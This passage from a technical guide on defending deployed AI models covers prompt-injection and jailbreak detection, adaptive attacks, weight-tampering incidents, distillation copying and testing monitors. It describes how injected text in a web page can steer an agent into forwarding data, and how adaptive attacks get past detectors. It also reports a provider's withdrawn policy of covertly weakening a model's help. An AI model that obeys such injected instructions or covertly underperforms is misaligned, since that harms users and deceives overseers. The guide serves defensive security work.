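The remedy is to combine detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. To check for shared mistakes, an operator can run both detectors on the same harmless traffic and count how often they flag the same request, rather than multiplying their separate error rates.

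### Testing against attackers who adapt

Testing a detector on a fixed set of old attacks shows how well it handles known attacks, but real attackers see which attempts fail and change the next one. If a detector stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Such an attacker would set off about 19 alarms on average before the first success. An operator who counts alarms per account can therefore notice a determined attacker whom the detector alone would eventually let through.

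In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. The earlier image detectors failed in the same way. Kramár and colleagues cite this work and say their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

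The tests of the Iris probe show the limits of replaying recorded attacks. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, and the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But Shade had attacked Beam without the probe, so it could not adapt to the probe's alarms. Even then, an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the probe missed at least one recorded attack for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks.

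Evading a detector can make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that got past the older Anthropic classifiers also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the wide gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

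### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A prompt injection may contain nothing that a harm classifier would recognise. "Forward this invoice to the address below" is harmless when the user writes it but an attack when it comes from a web page. The detector therefore needs the source of each piece of text, which the operator's software can record. It can then treat instructions in a retrieved document as suspicious and compare the agent's next action with the user's request. In the earlier café example, the user asked about opening hours, which did not require sending a reference number anywhere.

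Legitimate documents also contain instructions, so this rule also produces false alarms. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that an image can help a forbidden prompt get past a model's safeguards, so the operator has to monitor images as well as text.

Attack success rates vary widely with the agent's task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded, so in some situations the attacks evidently failed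 however often they were repeated.

Anthropic tested browser agents with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 per cent of individual attempts succeeded with the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about three-quarters of the time.

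Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, reports that no prompt injection attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

That is a large improvement in a few months, but attacks could still succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3 per cent. Attackers choose their scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An agent that can make payments should therefore ask for confirmation, even if every attack failed in testing.

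### When the words don't reveal the purpose

Some requests are harmful only because of who sends them. In one conversation from the Iris tests, an agent is asked to overwrite a billing database with random data as part of closing an account. The researchers wrote this as an attack, but an administrator retiring an old server could send nearly the same request. The probe flagged the conversation, while Kimi K3 did not.

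The same person can do both criminal and legitimate security work. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies under attack. Finding the flaw might look identical in both cases, and no classifier can distinguish them based on the request.

The operator then has to decide which users to inconvenience. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false positives because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Flagged questions went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic said its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That rate would be too high for refusals, but it is easier to accept when the customer still gets an answer.

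The other option is to check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Verification depends on the customer keeping its credentials safe. The extortion group in Anthropic's report stole AI keys from its victims' suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key that unlocks a less restricted model is worth more to a thief, so the operator should limit access to that model to tokens that are useless without a private key the caller never sends.

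## Responding to an alarm and testing the monitors

Most alarms have an innocent cause, and the person on duty has to work out quickly which ones don't. How much to do before the cause is known depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Taking one server out of a large group hardly affects anyone, so software can do it as soon as a hash fails to match. Banning an honest customer can halt that customer's business, so a person should review the evidence before a ban.

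| Alarm | Likeliest innocent cause | First check | Action if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attestation | A firmware or driver update that nobody registered | Which measurement failed, and did anyone change that part recently? | Keep withholding the key and take the machine out of service |
| Weight-hash mismatch | An outdated reference, for example after the server merged an adapter | Hash again, then compare with identical replicas | Isolate the replica, copy its memory, reload |
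| Replay divergence | A software update or a changed prompt template | Compare the logged versions, then replay on the same type of GPU | Stop routing to that deployment, scan its weights and check the answers for hidden data |
| Suspected copying | A large evaluation or an automated company workload | Has the customer registered a test? Do payment or network details link the accounts? | Limit or ban the whole linked group |
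| Adversarial input | A legitimate security question | Have a person or a different kind of detector read the request and its source | Block the answer, hold any action by the agent, review the account's other alarms |

Good logs shorten the first check. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the signals that each part of a confidential service should give its operator. A report of a failed attestation should include the claim or reference value that caused the failure. The key broker should report a denial separately from a "dependency error", which probably means that something the broker relies on has failed and the machine hasn't been evaluated yet. These entries contain request IDs and policy versions but no prompts, answers, keys or model data, so the operator can share them with more staff.

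### A constructed incident on one of 24 replicas

In this invented example, an operator serves the insurer's model from 24 replicas. Each holds 70 GB of weights on its own GPU, answers ten requests a second and hashes its weights about once a minute. At 14:06, the hash on replica 17 doesn't match the expected value.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | The gateway automatically stops sending requests to replica 17 | The other 23 each take about 4% more traffic. Up to 600 answers since the last clean scan are in doubt |
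| 14:07 | The operator revokes the replica's credential | Cancelling renewal isn't enough, because the current certificate may have most of an hour left. The gateway and databases also block it by serial number |
| 14:08 | The operator blocks release of the model key to every machine | The running replicas carry on, since they need the key only at start-up |
| 14:10 | An engineer hashes replica 17 again and checks the other 23 | Replica 17 gives the same wrong hash and the others match, so the reference is probably right |
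| 14:15 | Two people approve an encrypted copy of the replica's memory | Copying 80 GB of GPU memory and 256 GB of main memory takes just under 6 minutes at 1 GB per second |
| 14:30 | Engineers compare the copy with the approved weights | A single run of 4,096 bytes differs, which is 2,048 neighbouring 16-bit weights |
| 15:40 | They find the same 4,096 bytes in the replica's KV cache | A bug in the serving software wrote cached work to the wrong address |
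| 16:30 | The operator signs a new deployment manifest that turns off the faulty caching feature, then unblocks the key | All 24 replicas need a restart, one at a time |
| 16:40 | Replica 17 reloads from the signed copy and attests again | It receives the key and a new credential |
| 16:50 | Engineers hash the weights and run the known-answer prompts | Both match references from a trusted machine with the new settings. The replica gets 1% of its normal traffic, then all of it |

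Reloading at 14:10 would have restored the correct weights within minutes. It would also have erased the damaged weights and the cache entry needed to explain the damage, and the same bug could have hit any of the other 23 replicas the next day. Losing this evidence would be worse after an intrusion, because memory may hold the only copy of the attacker's code. Switching the machine off would also erase the memory, so the operator should cut its network connections and leave it running. Traffic has to stop before anyone copies the memory, since new requests would soon overwrite the cache.

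The operator still has to deal with the 600 doubtful answers. It can rerun those requests on a trusted copy of the model while the insurer holds any payments that depend on the answers. Claims staff can then decide the cases where the outcome changes. If the engineers had found no cause, the operator should have treated the incident as an intrusion by keeping the original machine for investigators, reloading the model on a different one, and replacing every key that replica 17 had held.

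### Responding to suspected copying

A provider that suspects an account of copying has five main options.

| Response | Effect on a copier | Effect on a wrongly suspected customer |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | None until the review ends | Usually none |
| Rate limits | Slows busy accounts | Slower service, which the customer can see and question |
| Identity verification | Each account needs a real or stolen identity | Delay and some loss of privacy |
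| Ban on linked accounts | Removes many accounts at once | Loss of service until an appeal succeeds |
| Covertly altered answers | Makes the collected data less useful | Worse answers and no reason to appeal |

Anyone reviewing an alarm has to consider more than the volume of requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that busy enterprise workloads can produce some of the same signals as copying.

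Rate limits are a sensible temporary measure during the review because the provider can easily lift them. A cap of 100 requests per account per day would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic by almost 90 per cent, but it would not have affected Moonshot's relay, which sent fewer than six requests per account.

Identity checks work best on the sign-up routes that copiers prefer. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most. Identity checks don't help when the copier uses a stolen key, because the real customer would pass them. In that case, the provider should contact the customer and replace the key.

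Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the copier replaces them. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against them all at once, although copying may continue during the investigation. A copier may also move to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards degraded its attempts, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

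### The dispute over covertly altered answers

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to SecureWorld, a provider would do this without telling the account holder, and could reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but still correct line of reasoning, or vary the style.

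The agencies argue that a copier who learns of the change can work around it. Anthropic describes a case that supports this, in which a lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for exposing Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Visible refusals help a copier run such a search by showing which techniques failed. A subtly worse answer is harder to recognise as a failure, and the copier may waste money training on it.

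The main objection, raised by The Next Web, is that each false positive gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer can't find out. The number of customers affected depends heavily on the detection threshold. Suppose a copier controls 500 of a service's 200,000 accounts, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the provider would degrade answers for 400 of the copier's accounts and 1,995 innocent ones. At 0.01 per cent, it would degrade answers for about 20 innocent accounts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, but Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies mean "high-confidence" malicious requests. These two standards could affect very different numbers of innocent customers.

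Secrecy also makes the detector's error rate hard to measure. Providers learn about mistaken bans when customers complain, but a customer who is given slightly shallower answers by mistake probably blames the model. Large copiers are better able to notice because, according to the advisory, they have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures".

The agencies would have providers inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of changes. But the provider first has to recognise who these people are, and an unannounced benchmark run can look just like copying. Evaluators had trouble even with a disclosed system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model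 had answered. Covert changes would leave no such record for them to find.

Anthropic had already tried something similar in June 2026, for a different purpose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would covertly give weaker help with frontier AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and former employees objected within hours, among them Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed it the day after release and apologised.

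Anthropic's explanation gives the best practical argument for secrecy, which is that visible safeguards have to withstand probing and so take time to get right, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The precedent isn't exact, because those limits applied to a whole subject, including honest work on it. The original system card, which Willison also quotes, listed the safeguards against distillation among the visible ones.

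Secretly altering the service a suspect receives is especially awkward for a provider that offers identity-bound inference. If the provider switches the suspect to a smaller model, an accurate receipt will reveal the switch, so the provider can hide it only by issuing a false one. If the provider adds a hidden instruction, a receipt that covers only the weights will be accurate but misleading. A customer who replays the answers may get different results and reasonably conclude that the provider is cheating.

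Visible measures are therefore the better default. A provider that still wants the covert option could reserve it for accounts that payment or network evidence already ties to a known campaign, require a second person's approval, set an end date and disclose the policy in its terms. With evidence that strong, it could usually ban the accounts instead, so secrecy only delays the copier's reaction.

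### Planting attacks to test the monitors

An operator can check its monitors with seeded tests, in which it plants a known attack and waits for the alarm. Each test needs a written limit on its scope, a way to undo it, and a few people who know about it. Everyone else should treat the alarm as real, because the test also checks whether anyone reads the alarm.

**Altering a weight.** The operator changes weights in the memory of a staging replica that serves no customers, after the model has loaded. Editing the weight file instead would test a different control, the signature check, which should stop the server from starting. The staging image contains a tool for writing to memory, so it needs its own measurement and must never qualify for production credentials.

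The test changes should range from one low-order bit to a pair of changes that cancel out in a plain sum, and should include some that the monitor is expected to miss most of the time. With one scan a minute, a change that lasts 5 seconds should set off an alarm in about 5 of 60 trials. If all 60 trials set off an alarm, the monitor is probably detecting the test tool.

To test whether the monitors detect a quantised copy of the model, the operator first tries to load a 4-bit copy, which the loader should refuse because it isn't on the approved list. The operator then approves the copy in staging only, sends it recorded or synthetic requests, and counts how many tokens the replay test needs before it raises an alarm. Serving the copy to real customers without telling them would be the kind of substitution the monitor is meant to detect.

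To test whether the monitors detect copying, a team at the provider runs an authorised copying campaign. It opens, say, 50 accounts with different payment cards and sends about 1,640 questions a week, as in Khilar's simulations. In later rounds, it adds padding or increases the traffic slowly. The team also runs a harmless benchmark from another group of accounts for comparison. It keeps a sealed list of its accounts so that the provider can reverse any bans and remove the test traffic from the data used to set the monitor's threshold. The provider also has to make sure the accounts' details aren't shared with other companies as signs of a real attack.

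Teams also need to practice their response to an alarm. eSecurity Planet recommends exercises that cover account abuse, copying through proxies, misuse of credentials and escalation. In the replica example, a useful drill would measure how long a revoked certificate still gives access to the customer database.

### How much a clean test result supports

Suppose a monitor detects all 60 planted changes. If its true detection rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be *p*⁶⁰. The lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

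*p* = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951

The test therefore supports a detection rate of at least about 95 per cent, but only for attacks like those tested. For example, sixty flips of the highest exponent bit provide no evidence about whether the monitor detects flips in low-order bits. The trials must also be reasonably independent, so repeating one change 60 times on one machine is closer to a single trial than to 60.

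The same method applies to false alarms. If the monitor raises none in 24 weeks, the highest weekly rate *q* that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The monitor could still raise a false alarm in about 12 per cent of weeks, or six weeks a year.

| Result | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 of 60 attacks detected | Detection rate of at least 95.1% |
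| 59 of 60 detected | At least 92.3% |
| 299 of 299 detected | At least 99% |
| No false alarm in 24 weeks | False alarms in at most 11.7% of weeks |
| No false alarm in 299 weeks | At most 1% of weeks |

An operator can run 299 planted attacks in a few days, but observing a monitor for 299 weeks takes nearly six years. Counting each replica separately doesn't solve this. Twenty-four replicas over 24 weeks give 576 replica-weeks and an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on each replica's weekly false-alarm rate, but the chance that at least one of the 24 raises a false alarm in a given week is then up to 12 per cent again. Running the monitor on old traffic helps, as long as the operator didn't use that traffic to set the threshold.

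### What an assessor should ask for

In April 2024, NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published joint security guidance for AI systems. Its goals include assuring that operators have mitigated known vulnerabilities and providing controls to "protect, detect, and respond to malicious activity". An assessor can request records for each of these goals. The guidance predates GPUThor and the attacks on DDR5 memory, so the assessor should ask about those by name.

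- **Known vulnerabilities:** the lowest firmware version that the attestation policy accepts, the date of its last change, and the GPU settings for error correction and the IOMMU.
- **Identity:** the signed manifest, the current list of accepted models, and proof that a server refused a withdrawn version.
- **Attestation and keys:** logs of approvals and refusals with reasons, policy versions and reference-value IDs, plus the names of everyone who can edit the policy. If a year of logs contains no refusals, the assessor should ask whether anyone has tested the verifier.
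- **Monitoring:** the schedule of scans and replays, including the ones that didn't run, and the false-positive rate on the operator's own traffic.
- **Seeded tests:** every result since the last major software change, including misses, with the number of trials and a description of the attacks.
- **Response:** the full file on one real incident or drill, from the alarm to the reopening, with the time each step took.
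- **Treatment of customers:** how many accounts the provider limited or banned, how many appeals succeeded, and whether it ever alters answers without telling the customer.

The incident file should also state what the attackers didn't reach and how the operator knows. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and states that the people behind it didn't break OpenAI's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. An assessor would ask for the logs that support each of those three statements.

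An operator preparing for a review will choose its best examples, so the assessor should pick the dates and replicas. The assessor should then ask staff to change one weight in staging and time how long someone takes to respond.
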